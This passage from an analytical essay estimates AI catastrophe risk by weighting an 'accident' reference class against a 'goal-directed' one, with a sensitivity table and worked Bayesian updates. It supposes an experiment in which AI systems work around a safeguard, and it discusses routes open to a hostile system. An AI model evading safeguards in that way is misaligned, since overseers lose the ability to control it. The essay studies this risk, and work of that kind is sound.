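| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 2.55% |
| Accident risk falls to zero | 0% | 5% | 50% | 2.50% |
| Accident risk is ten times higher | 1% | 5% | 50% | 3.00% |
| Goal-directed risk doubles | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 5.05% |
| Goal-directed class is unlikely | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 0.59% |
| Goal-directed class is very unlikely | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 0.20% |

Better accident data could hardly change the estimate. Even proof that the accident risk was zero would lower the total by only 0.05 percentage points. The two classes contribute equally when the goal-directed class has a weight of about 2%, so accident data account for most of the estimate only for someone who is more than 98% sure that AI belongs with ordinary technologies.

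Evidence about which class is right matters far more. Suppose researchers test whether AI systems work around a safeguard, and this is ten times likelier if the goal-directed description is correct than if the accident description is. If the systems do work around it, the weight on the goal-directed class rises from 50% to 91% and the estimate rises to 4.55%. If the experiment instead gives a result that is ten times likelier under the accident description, the estimate falls to 0.55%. A full period without a catastrophe would be much less informative. It would lower the weight only from 50% to 48.7%, because both descriptions make such a period very likely.

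The same arithmetic makes the method easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a class with a frightening number, and a 2% weight on a class that gives 50% adds about one percentage point to the total. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI risk estimates lack a proper foundation applies most strongly to the 5% and the weights, which are the inputs that matter. Their view does not remove the problem, because someone who thinks the true risk may be zero, but isn't sure, still has to decide how much weight to put on the alternative.

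Accident records can help with those inputs even though the accident rate is barely relevant. They contain evidence on how safeguards decay, how often several fail together and how organisations respond to warnings, which all affect how many routes would be open to a hostile system. Rasmussen makes a similar distinction for ordinary hazards. Managers can control frequent small accidents by tracking statistics, and medium-sized ones, such as train crashes, by redesigning after each disaster. Nuclear meltdowns must be too rare for either approach to work, so engineers have to predict how one could happen and keep checking that their assumptions hold while the plant runs.
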